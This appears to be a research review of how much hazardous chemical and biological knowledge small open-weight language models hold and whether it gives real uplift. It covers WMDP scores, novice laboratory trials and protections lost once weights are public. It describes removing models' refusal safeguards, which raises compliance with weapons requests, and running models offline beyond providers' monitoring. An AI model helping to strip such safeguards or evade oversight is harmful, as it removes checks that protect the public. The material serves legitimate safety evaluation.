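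The way a molecule is written can also affect the results. Ethanol can be CCO or OCC in SMILES, and a larger molecule may have many valid strings. *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations* tests whether chemical models treat different strings for the same molecule as equivalent. A general-purpose model's training data may include one string thousands of times and another never. Databases and software also differ in how they write salts and mark the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, both of which add characters. If the toxic and non-toxic compounds came from different sources, these differences in notation alone could make a model seem to know one group better.

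One remedy is to score several strings for each molecule. *Structural optimization of drug molecules with incrementally trained language models*, a paper on drug design, rewrites each structure ten times and averages the perplexities. Doing the same in the audit would also help show what the models had learned, since a gap that appeared only with the standard strings would suggest that the models had memorised those strings.

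### What drug designers learned about perplexity

Chemists have run into a related problem when using perplexity to choose new drug candidates. Moret, Grisoni and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity-Based Molecule Ranking and Bias Estimation of Chemical Language Models*, pretrained a small specialised model on about 1.6 million molecules from a drug-research database. They then fine-tuned it on 5 to 40 molecules known to act on a particular protein and had it generate new ones, repeating this for ten proteins. They hoped that molecules with low perplexity would be most like the fine-tuning examples, and so the most promising.

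This only partly worked. Perplexity correlated at about 0.5 with how different a new molecule was from the examples. Some molecules scored well only because they resembled molecules common in the pretraining data, which Moret and colleagues call pretraining bias.

To detect the influence of pretraining, they ranked every new molecule by perplexity twice, once under the fine-tuned model and once under the same model before fine-tuning. They attributed a molecule to pretraining if fine-tuning had made it less likely. More than 40% of the molecules met this criterion during the first 20 rounds of fine-tuning, and the share stayed above 10% until the end. It was at most 3% among the 50 molecules with the lowest perplexity, so low perplexity did carry some information about the fine-tuning examples.

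In the audit, a general-purpose model may likewise give a structure low perplexity because the compound appeared often in its training data, or because the string resembles many others in that data. Moret and colleagues separated two influences by comparing two versions of one model. An audit of toxic compounds also needs a comparison, ideally with a model that has learned what structures generally look like from data in which no compound appears more often than any other.

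A very simple model could help test whether toxic compounds get lower perplexity because their text strings are easier to predict. *Bayesian molecular design with a chemical language model* describes one that was trained on 50,000 compounds from PubChem and predicts each character of a structure's string from the few characters before it. If a researcher trained such a model on a list in which every compound appeared once, it could not favour the famous ones. If it still gave the toxic group lower perplexity, the strings themselves would be at least part of the reason.

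### Familiarity and know-how

Even if all these checks support the audit's finding that models are more familiar with the structures of toxic compounds, that would not show that the models know how to make or use them. A SMILES string identifies a compound but does not include its effects, the dose that causes harm, or the practical steps for producing it. A model can predict the string's characters without having learned any of those.

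Models often fail to work out even simple facts from a structure they are given. Yan and colleagues asked models for the molecular formula, which can be found just by counting the atoms. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 3% of the time when given SMILES and 80% when given the more explicit notation. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, was right 58% of the time with SMILES and 90% with the other notation.

Knowledge about a compound also has separate parts. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), a test of how safely models handle chemistry questions, separates a compound's properties, uses and synthesis. A small model could therefore predict a notorious compound's structure well but, as the previous section suggested, know few technical details about it.

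The test can also miss knowledge. Newspapers, histories and safety sheets mostly refer to compounds by name and rarely include SMILES, so a model could be trained on a lot of text about a compound and still predict its structure badly. Perplexity on structures is therefore a weak guide to what information a model could give someone in ordinary language.

Creo and Correa are fairly cautious in saying that the bias "may" improve performance on tasks involving hazardous materials, which would include harmless tasks such as flagging a dangerous compound in a stockroom. But they also write that the risk is "embedded in the models' core knowledge", which goes further than a difference in perplexity can support. The audit shows a difference in familiarity with structures. To call it a risk, they would need evidence that the models can say more about the toxic compounds and that someone could use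 that information to do harm.

### A study that would settle it

A better study would start by pairing each toxic compound with a non-toxic one that appears in about as many papers and about as many documents in open training collections. The two should also have similar numbers of tokens, atoms and rings, and the same software should generate both SMILES strings. Many of the non-toxic compounds could be common medicines, food ingredients or solvents. The study should group chronically and acutely toxic compounds separately, and check that every "non-toxic" compound has been assessed for toxicity.

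The models should then answer questions about harmless properties, such as a compound's boiling point, colour or year of discovery, without multiple-choice options. If a model has stored toxic compounds better, it should recall ordinary facts about them better too, so the questions need not ask for anything dangerous. For numerical answers, Busch and colleagues' digit test would distinguish recall from a good estimate. It detected recall of textbook boiling points in all 22 of their models. The questions should identify compounds by name as well as by structure.

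The researchers should also test several sizes of one model family, such as the 1-, 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training text, so a difference in their results is more likely to come from size. Using the pretrained versions would keep refusals out of the results.

The possible explanations predict different results:

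| Reason for the gap | Simple model that saw each compound once | Recall of harmless facts, before matching | Recall of harmless facts, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write more about toxic compounds | Little or no gap | Better for toxic compounds | No difference |
| Toxic compounds have easier strings | Clear gap | No difference | No difference |
| Toxicity matters in some further way | Little or no gap | Better for toxic compounds | Better for toxic compounds |

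More than one of these explanations could be true, and the study could estimate how much each contributes. Comparing models of different sizes would provide another check. If models recall toxic compounds better because those compounds get more research attention, the gap in recall should widen as small models get larger. Under Smith and colleagues' formula from the previous section, increasing the literature from 1,000 papers to 10,000 adds about 0.01 to the recall score of a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.07 to that of a 30-billion-parameter one. If the cause is easier strings, even the smallest model should show the gap in perplexity, and recall should not differ between toxic and harmless compounds at any size.

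On present evidence, the greater attention toxic compounds receive and their easier strings together seem enough to explain the audit's results, and nothing yet points to a further effect of toxicity. Comparing toxic and harmless compounds matched on both factors would test directly for such an effect, but it would also remove a difference in attention that matters to a developer. Toxic compounds attract more writing partly because they are toxic, and a model trained on that writing has whatever extra knowledge it provides. To learn whether a particular model knows more about hazardous chemicals than about others, a developer should therefore look at unmatched recall scores, using compounds chosen because they could serve as weapons.

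## How do small models score on tests of hazardous knowledge?

Developers often check a model's hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Even models with about 3 billion parameters score as well as or slightly better than human experts in both biology and chemistry. But WMDP tests whether a model can recognize the right answer, and small models do much worse when they have to produce an answer themselves.

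### What WMDP contains

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how someone might develop each kind of weapon, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

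A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP asks about closely related facts, on the assumption that a model that knows the dangerous ones probably knows these too. Li and colleagues removed questions that experts considered too sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and the team checked the set against US export controls. The team also left out some areas of biology entirely. Much of what remains is fairly ordinary, and nearly a third of the chemistry questions cover general knowledge.

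The 122 biology questions removed as too sensitive were used privately to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on both sets. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, although a score on 122 questions is accurate only to within about 8 percentage points, and the private questions were also multiple-choice.

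Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score does not show a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, though few small models score low enough to be ruled out.

### Scores from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters

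The widest comparison across model sizes comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), published by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. For each question, they took the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal could not lower the score.

A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

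accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

The table applies this correction to FAR.AI's results for the models as released.

| Model | Biology accuracy | Biology, corrected | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 0.43 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.56 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 0.55 | 46% | 0.28 |
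| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 0.64 | 53% | 0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 0.75 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 0.76 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 0.79 | 64% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85% | 0.80 | 73% | 0.64 |

In the Llama family, the corrected biology score rises from about 0.4 at 1 billion parameters to 0.8 at 405 billion. Size matters more in chemistry, where the smallest model's corrected score is less than a third of the largest model's, compared with about half in biology.

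The corrected score can still overstate the share of questions a model answers without guessing. A model that always rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two gets half the questions right. The formula gives it a score of 0.33, although it guessed every answer.

Recognition also seems to decline less than recall as models get smaller. Llama-3.1 8B's corrected biology score is 80% of the 405-billion-parameter version's, but its share of fully verified references on Smith and colleagues' reference test was only about 40% of the larger model's. This comparison is rough because the two tests cover different subjects.

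### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

A model that refuses every harmful request is not much use to an attacker, whatever it knows. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore combined knowledge and willingness into one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

WMDP accuracy × share of harmful requests the model answers.

A separate set of open-ended requests, 283 on biological weapons and 312 on chemical ones, measured the models' willingness to help. A language model judged whether each reply complied. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

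The Llama models answered 18% or less of biology requests with their safeguards in place, and between 58% and 80% after the safeguards were removed. WMDP accuracy barely changed, which is direct evidence that refusal training had left the knowledge in place. Effective dangerous capability rose from 0.01 to 0.33 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.03 to 0.68 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

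The gap grows with size because a model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero however much it knows, whereas without safeguards, a larger model's extra knowledge raises its score. The larger unprotected models also answered more of the requests, which accounts for slightly less than half of the increase. However, the gap was slightly smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the 70-billion-parameter model already answered 18% of the requests as released.

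The measure overstates how capable small models are because it doesn't correct accuracy for guessing. A model that knew nothing but answered every request would score 0.25. With corrected accuracy, the unprotected 405-billion-parameter model scores 2.6 times as high as the 1-billion-parameter one, instead of 2.1 times.

The measure also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on WMDP's mostly harmless questions. Nobody checked whether the replies to the harmful requests were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models do worse on dangerous questions, the measure will overstate what they can do.

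An unsafe model can also have a small gap if its safeguards were weak to begin with. As released, the two smallest Qwen models answered about three-quarters of the biology requests. For a model that anyone can alter, the score without safeguards is more informative than the gap.

### Does hazardous knowledge shrink more slowly?

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the same models' scores on both WMDP and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparing the two can show whether small models lose less hazardous knowledge than other knowledge, as they would if models kept hazardous knowledge unusually well.

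Comparing WMDP scores with MMLU-Pro scores requires correcting for guessing, which earns about 25% on WMDP but only about 10% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Llama-3.1 8B scored 53.2% on WMDP chemistry and 48.0% on MMLU-Pro, while the 405-billion-parameter version scored 69.4% and 73.8%. The smaller model's raw score is 77% of the larger one's on hazardous chemistry but only 65% on general knowledge. After correcting for guessing, the figures are 64% and 60%, so most of the difference disappears.

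The table shows the smaller model's corrected score as a share of the larger model's. The last row uses figures from Li and colleagues and the older MMLU exam, which has four options per question.

| Models compared | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B and 405B | 78% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B and 72B | 86% | 73% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B | 79% | not given | 70% |

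As models get smaller, their scores on hazardous chemistry fall about as fast as their scores on general knowledge. The differences, 4 points in one direction and 2 in the other, are too small to mean much, because the test has about 400 questions and each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

In all three comparisons, biology scores fall more slowly than general-knowledge scores as models get smaller, but the hazardous nature of the questions may not be the reason. The biology questions seem to be easier, for human experts as well as for models, and large models gain little from extra size because they already get most of them right. MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning, which small models are worse at. When Shanghai AI Lab let Qwen3 8B reason before answering, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 55.4% to 72.1%, although its stored knowledge had not changed, while its WMDP biology score rose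 only from 77.0% to 78.6%. Some of the apparent loss of general knowledge in small models is therefore weaker reasoning.

Small models can evidently recognise a lot of specialist knowledge that has nothing to do with weapons. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports a score of 57.6% for Llama-3.2 3B, between its WMDP scores in chemistry and biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 89.3%, and the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 90.7%.

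These results do not support the idea that small models retain hazardous knowledge better than other knowledge. A firmer answer for biology would need harmless biology questions as hard as WMDP's.

### Beating the experts

Shanghai AI Lab compares the scores of the models it tested with expert baselines that Dev and colleagues collected in 2025. The baselines are 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry, each from two specialists who worked without reference materials. Every model beat both baselines. Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 65.0% in chemistry. After correcting for guessing, its chemistry score is 0.53 and the experts' is 0.24.

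This is less alarming than it sounds, because the bar is low. Two people are a very small sample. The questions also cover many specialities, while a working chemist knows one or two well and looks up the rest. Llama-3.2 1B, which rarely produced a verifiable reference when Smith and colleagues tested it, came within about 3 points of the chemistry experts in FAR.AI's test, so the test measures only a small part of what specialists can do.

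Mistral Small beat the experts by 19 points on WMDP biology, but experts outscored the small models on Shanghai AI Lab's other tests, which are closer to practical work. Each BioLP-Bench question is an ordinary laboratory protocol with an added mistake that would make the experiment fail, and the model has to find the mistake without a list of options. Experts found 38.4% of the mistakes, Mistral Small 14.7% and Llama-3.1 8B 2.3%. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, experts scored 79.0% and Mistral Small 47.2%.

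Small models may since have caught up on some of this, because finding a mistake in a protocol depends partly on reasoning, where they have improved quickly. By July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, higher than the experts. But finding a mistake in a written protocol is easier than carrying out the experiment.

Developers disagree about what a WMDP score means. Shanghai AI Lab takes scores above the expert baseline as a sign that hazardous chemical knowledge "could be readily accessible" to people who want to misuse it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 62.4% in chemistry, 19 points above the same baseline, and describes this as a limited capability. A score above the baseline is not enough on its own to justify either interpretation.

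### Scores in 2026

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter programming model, which is close to the small range. Meta ran a set of tests that included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, and found that the model consistently did no better than three much larger open models. These results are only a rough guide to small general models, because a programming model may know less biology than a general model of its size.

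In slightly older tests by Shanghai AI Lab, two models of the same size, released a year apart, scored about the same. Qwen-2.5 32B, from 2024, scored 80.7% in biology and 59.8% in chemistry. Qwen3 32B, from 2025, scored 82.9% and 60.3% when it answered without reasoning first. Differences this small could be due to chance, which fits Li's finding that newer models don't recall many more facts than older ones of the same size.

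Reasoning can raise the scores without adding any knowledge. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B's chemistry score rose from 54.7% to 61.8%, presumably because some answers can be worked out. A reasonable guess for a current general model of about 12 billion parameters, such as Gemma 4 12B, is therefore 55 to 65% in chemistry and near 80% in biology. A model small enough for most phones would probably score in the 40s or low 50s in chemistry. Confirming these estimates would require testing the models.

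WMDP is less useful for the largest models, which have stopped improving on it. The best chemistry score in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is 78.2%, about the same as the 79.4% Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 frontier models on eight biology tests. A forum post with the same title lists WMDP's biology questions among the tests that no longer track progress well.

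*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about many biology test items, but finds that the hardest ones still separate strong models from weaker ones. Small models have more room to improve, so WMDP can still show whether one small model knows more than another.

### Answering without a list

Multiple-choice tests give a model four options, which an attacker would not have, so scores can overstate what the model will produce. Shanghai AI Lab notes this limitation in its own results. It adds that its simple prompts may have missed abilities that a determined user could bring out, so the scores can also understate what a skilled user could get from the model.

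*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 631 open-ended biological design tasks with a harmful purpose. An attempt passed only if the model complied and specialised software rated the result as both biologically plausible and harmful.

The 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters had a median pass rate of 1.5%, compared with 11.4% for all 32 models. Nine of the 12 passed less than 5% of the time. They refused very few of the tasks, so the low rates mostly reflect a lack of ability. But two of the 12 passed more than 10% of the time, so a developer cannot assume that a small model will fail such a test.

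These tasks test design skill more than memory, so the results do not translate directly into a recall score. A pass is also only a software prediction. Quan and colleagues did not make or test anything in a laboratory, and they say a pass does not show the result would work.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, describes a check based on written answers. With refusals removed, the models gave realistic-looking replies to requests about weapons, but the replies the developers examined lacked necessary information and added nothing to what is already on the web. This is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because the developers were checking a model they wanted to release. An automatic judge of willingness could easily miss that such competent-looking replies are inadequate.

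Developers could measure recall directly by asking a model WMDP's questions without the answer options. Many questions would need rewriting because they make sense only with a list to choose from, and experts would have to mark the answers. Developers could do this privately for a few hundred questions and publish only the scores.

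## Does what a small model recalls help anyone cause harm?

No published trial seems to have tested whether a small model on someone's own computer helps them do anything dangerous. The closest evidence comes from trials of frontier models. Those models made novices much better at answering biology questions, but little or no better at finishing laboratory work. Small models recall fewer facts than the models in those trials, so recall alone is unlikely to help more. But a small model can also explain a document or help plan a task, and both depend less on recall.

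### From information to an attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain of stages in which someone forms an intention and an idea, finds data describing a pathogen, turns the data into a live organism, grows and tests it, and releases it. A chemical attack has similar stages, so the table treats the two together.

| Stage | What it requires | What recalled facts could add |
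|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person or group that wants to cause harm | Almost nothing |
| Planning | A choice of agent and a realistic plan for the later stages | Names, properties and explanations of technical terms |
| Materials | Controlled ingredients or a live organism, plus equipment | Knowing what is needed, but not access to it |
| Production | Practised hands, a suitable workplace and repeated attempts | Possible reasons for a failure, if the model has them right |
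| Delivery | Getting a working agent to people | General background that the attacker would still have to test |

Facts matter most in planning, which limits how much they can change the overall odds. Suppose an attack succeeds only if every stage does, and that someone with an internet connection already has an 80% chance of getting the planning right. A perfect source of facts would raise this to 100%, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise by a factor of

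1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Suppose planning already had an 80% chance of success and the later stages together had a 1% chance. Making planning certain to succeed would raise the total from 0.8% to 1%. These numbers are invented, but improving a stage that is already easy can never help much. The argument fails if planning is hard for a novice with the internet, or if the same facts also make production easier. When Peppin and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at the later stages.

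### How chemistry and biology differ

A chemical does not reproduce, so an attacker has to make or obtain all of it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, reviews the practical barriers. Historically, illicit production has required long experience of fixing and scaling up reactions, as well as controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. Knowing a compound's name or hazard category provides none of these. The well-known compounds that a small model recalls best are probably also the most likely to be on control lists already.

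Quantity is less of an obstacle in biology because some pathogens reproduce. The difficulty is getting a working live sample and keeping it alive and uncontaminated, which takes hands-on experience. Peppin and colleagues adapt a 2018 assessment by the US National Academies that rates the barriers as medium or high for every type of pathogen it considers. They also cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

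Researchers have studied biological misuse much more than chemical misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention, and that researchers who directly test whether a model helps with weapons could break national laws or weapons treaties. The trials described below are all about biology. Applying their results to chemistry is reasonable where the barrier is hands-on skill, but they provide no evidence about whether a model would help someone obtain controlled chemicals or scale up production.

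### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, worked in a biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

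Participants used a low-risk virus in five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

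They therefore added a post-hoc analysis, one not planned in advance, that combined results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the analysis, was 0.74 to 2.62. Models could thus have reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold improvement but not against a doubling.

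For the three core tasks as a sequence, the same analysis gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by these figures gives 8.7% with models, with a range of 4.6% to 15.5%. Even at the top of that range, most novices would fail.

Models did seem to help people get started. When the task was to keep human cells alive and growing, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group. An attacker with more than eight weeks might eventually turn that head start into a finished product. But a real attacker would also have to set up a working laboratory, obtain all the materials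 and combine the tasks into one continuous process, none of which the trial required.

Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from early August, GPT-5. The trial used these models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The companies hosted all of the models, so none was a small model running locally.

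The best small models, such as Muse Glimmer, may now reason about as well as some of the models in the trial, but they store far fewer facts. Models that fit on a phone reason less well and store even less. The trial is therefore a rough guide to what a strong small model could do with good documents, and it probably overstates what one could do from memory. Testing this would require a trial with four groups: one with only the internet, one with a small model, one with the same model and a set of documents, and one with a frontier model.

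### Better answers, unskilled hands

Novices gained much more from models when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on problems from eight biosecurity-related tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They worked either with frontier models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them.

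The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, or a success rate of 18%. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large improvement. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so some of the novices' gain may have come from passing on the models' answers. That works for written tasks but not for laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells look healthy, which people find hard to put into words and mostly learn by doing or watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language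 model, perhaps because a video can show technique.

Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than experts assume. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Models can also put some practical knowledge into words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and some systems can give real-time advice based on video and audio.

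In chemistry, automation may reduce the need for hands-on skill. The OPCW working group describes laboratories where robots carry out experiments that users design remotely, and software that chooses what to try next. Both are still found mostly in advanced research, and the information stored in a small model does not give anyone access to such a laboratory.

### Are the facts already public?

One argument for worrying less about recall is that anyone can look the facts up. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon, because they provided no new information beyond what was on the internet. Two experiments in Peppin and colleagues' review support this. In a study by the research organisation RAND, 45 participants drew up attack plans, and plans made with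 a language model and the internet did not score significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit in a study of 100 people. Both used models that are now several years old.

Zhang and colleagues' results contradict the simple version of this argument. Their control group had the internet and plenty of time, but still answered only about 5% of the problems correctly. Public information can be hard for a novice to find, understand and combine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that although the information is already online, models let novices find it and put it in context faster. If so, planning is harder than the 80% in the earlier example implies, and help with it could matter more.

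A small model's help may not depend on what it remembers, because someone can give it a document or a search tool, and it then only has to read and explain. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a virology exercise, every participant received the key published paper. Those with models scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.582 for those without, a statistically insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues think there was no significant difference because the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. The evidence is weak, because participants did not receive part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. Still, it suggests that much of the models' advantage on the other tests came from finding the right information.

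If documents can replace a small model's memory, its recall adds little to the danger, and poor recall does not make it safe. Recall would still matter to someone who does not know what to search for, since a model can suggest unfamiliar terms, and to someone who avoids searching because searches leave records. In both cases, though, the well-known facts that a small model recalls are also the easiest to find elsewhere.

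### A private, patient tutor

Other people worry less about any single fact than about a model that acts as a tutor, answering endless questions, combining facts from scattered sources and leaving no record of the conversation.

The concern about privacy is well founded. The OPCW working group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use online chemistry tools, such as repeated high-risk requests. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider sees their requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about cyberattacks, where open-weight models let attackers work offline and without oversight. But a textbook leaves no record of its reader's questions either. A private model removes one chance to notice an attacker early, but it doesn't make the stages after planning, such as obtaining materials, any easier.

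The evidence is mixed on whether people get more help from a model by using it for longer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The model group also became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. By contrast, on most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, novices with models kept improving as they worked, while novices without them barely improved. Long conversations seem to help most when the whole problem can be solved on a computer.

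Zhang and colleagues' results are also good evidence that frontier models can help novices combine scattered facts. A small model is probably worse at this, since Mistral Small 3.1 found few of the mistakes in laboratory protocols, although newer small models reason better.

In both the RAND study and Hong and colleagues' trial, everyone who had a model also had the internet. So neither experiment shows how well someone would do offline with only a local model, which is when recall would matter most.

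### What errors do

A small model is most likely to invent specialist details, which are also the ones that would add most to what is already widely known. An expert might notice a mistake, but a novice often lacks the knowledge needed to spot it.

Even frontier models caused this problem in the laboratory trial. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Novices with models asked for their first materials sooner than novices without them, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Zhang and colleagues found that even when novices were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without.

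Errors also add up. If a plan depends on ten details and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

At 70% accuracy per detail, it falls to about 0.03. Real users can do better by checking. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of people with models tried to verify the answers, and participants in the laboratory trial could repeat a task as often as they liked. But checking takes time, and someone who checks every detail against another source gains less from the model's memory.

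Unreliability is still a poor safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that giving a model documents to draw on can reduce its errors. A novice who follows wrong advice may also injure themselves or people nearby. The OPCW working group lists over-reliance on automated outputs and insufficient expertise among the causes of misuse, which it says can be unintentional. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined user more than a refusal does, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Even if so, the same wrong answer could harm a student or technician with a legitimate safety question.

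### How the main assessments differ

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They warned against reading this as a dismissal of the risk, and asked researchers to study the whole chain of steps leading to harm and to concentrate on models built or retrained for biology. They thought the evidence suggested that a language model was unlikely to pose a risk if it lacked specialised biological data or abilities and could not help at the later stages. Most small general-purpose models fit this description when released, though someone could fine-tune one on specialised data.

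The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 before Hong and colleagues' results, gives more cause for concern. It concludes that AI systems can lower the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons, but that it is still substantially uncertain how much this changes the actual risk. It cites controlled studies and new tests suggesting that models help substantially more than the internet alone, and says larger studies are needed to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' trial was such a study, and it did not confirm a substantial benefit for completing laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues' later results fit the report's assessment better, but only for tasks on a computer.

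The OPCW working group is mainly concerned with specialised chemistry software and automated laboratories, which it thinks could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or make toxic chemicals. It says some of this software can run locally. The group gives less attention to language models and does not estimate how much they help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. The statement warned more broadly that frontier AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse as it improved at tasks such as pathogen design.

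Much of the disagreement arises because the assessments cover different systems at different times. Peppin and colleagues' view is now out of date for frontier models, which have improved a great deal since 2024. It still seems about right for what a small model can recall without documents or tools, because small models have barely improved at storing facts. A small model that can read documents and reason well is harder to judge, and the 2024 evidence is a poor guide to it.

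## What protection is left once the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control the copies people download. The remaining protection is built into the weights, as the model's refusals and any gaps the developer deliberately left in its knowledge. Refusals are cheap to remove, and although gaps are harder to fill, one estimate puts the computing cost below $100 for someone who already has suitable training data.

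### What ends at download

| Protection | On a hosted service | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can look for warning signs in requests and across accounts | The company cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
| Filtering | Separate programs can block a request or a reply | Users can run the model without those programs |
| Banning | The company can close an account and alert other companies or the authorities | There is no account to close |
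| Correction | The company can fix a weak safeguard for all users at once | The company can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | The company can take down its own download page, but other copies remain |
| Refusals | The company decides which version of the model people use | Refusals last until someone alters the weights |
| Missing knowledge | The model cannot recall what it never learned | The gap lasts until someone trains the knowledge in or supplies a document |

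Some people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can monitor and ban its customers. Small models are easy to use without such a company because they run on computers that people already own.

### What a hosted service caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and all of the work had possible benefits, such as new medicines or earlier detection of dangerous viruses. Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

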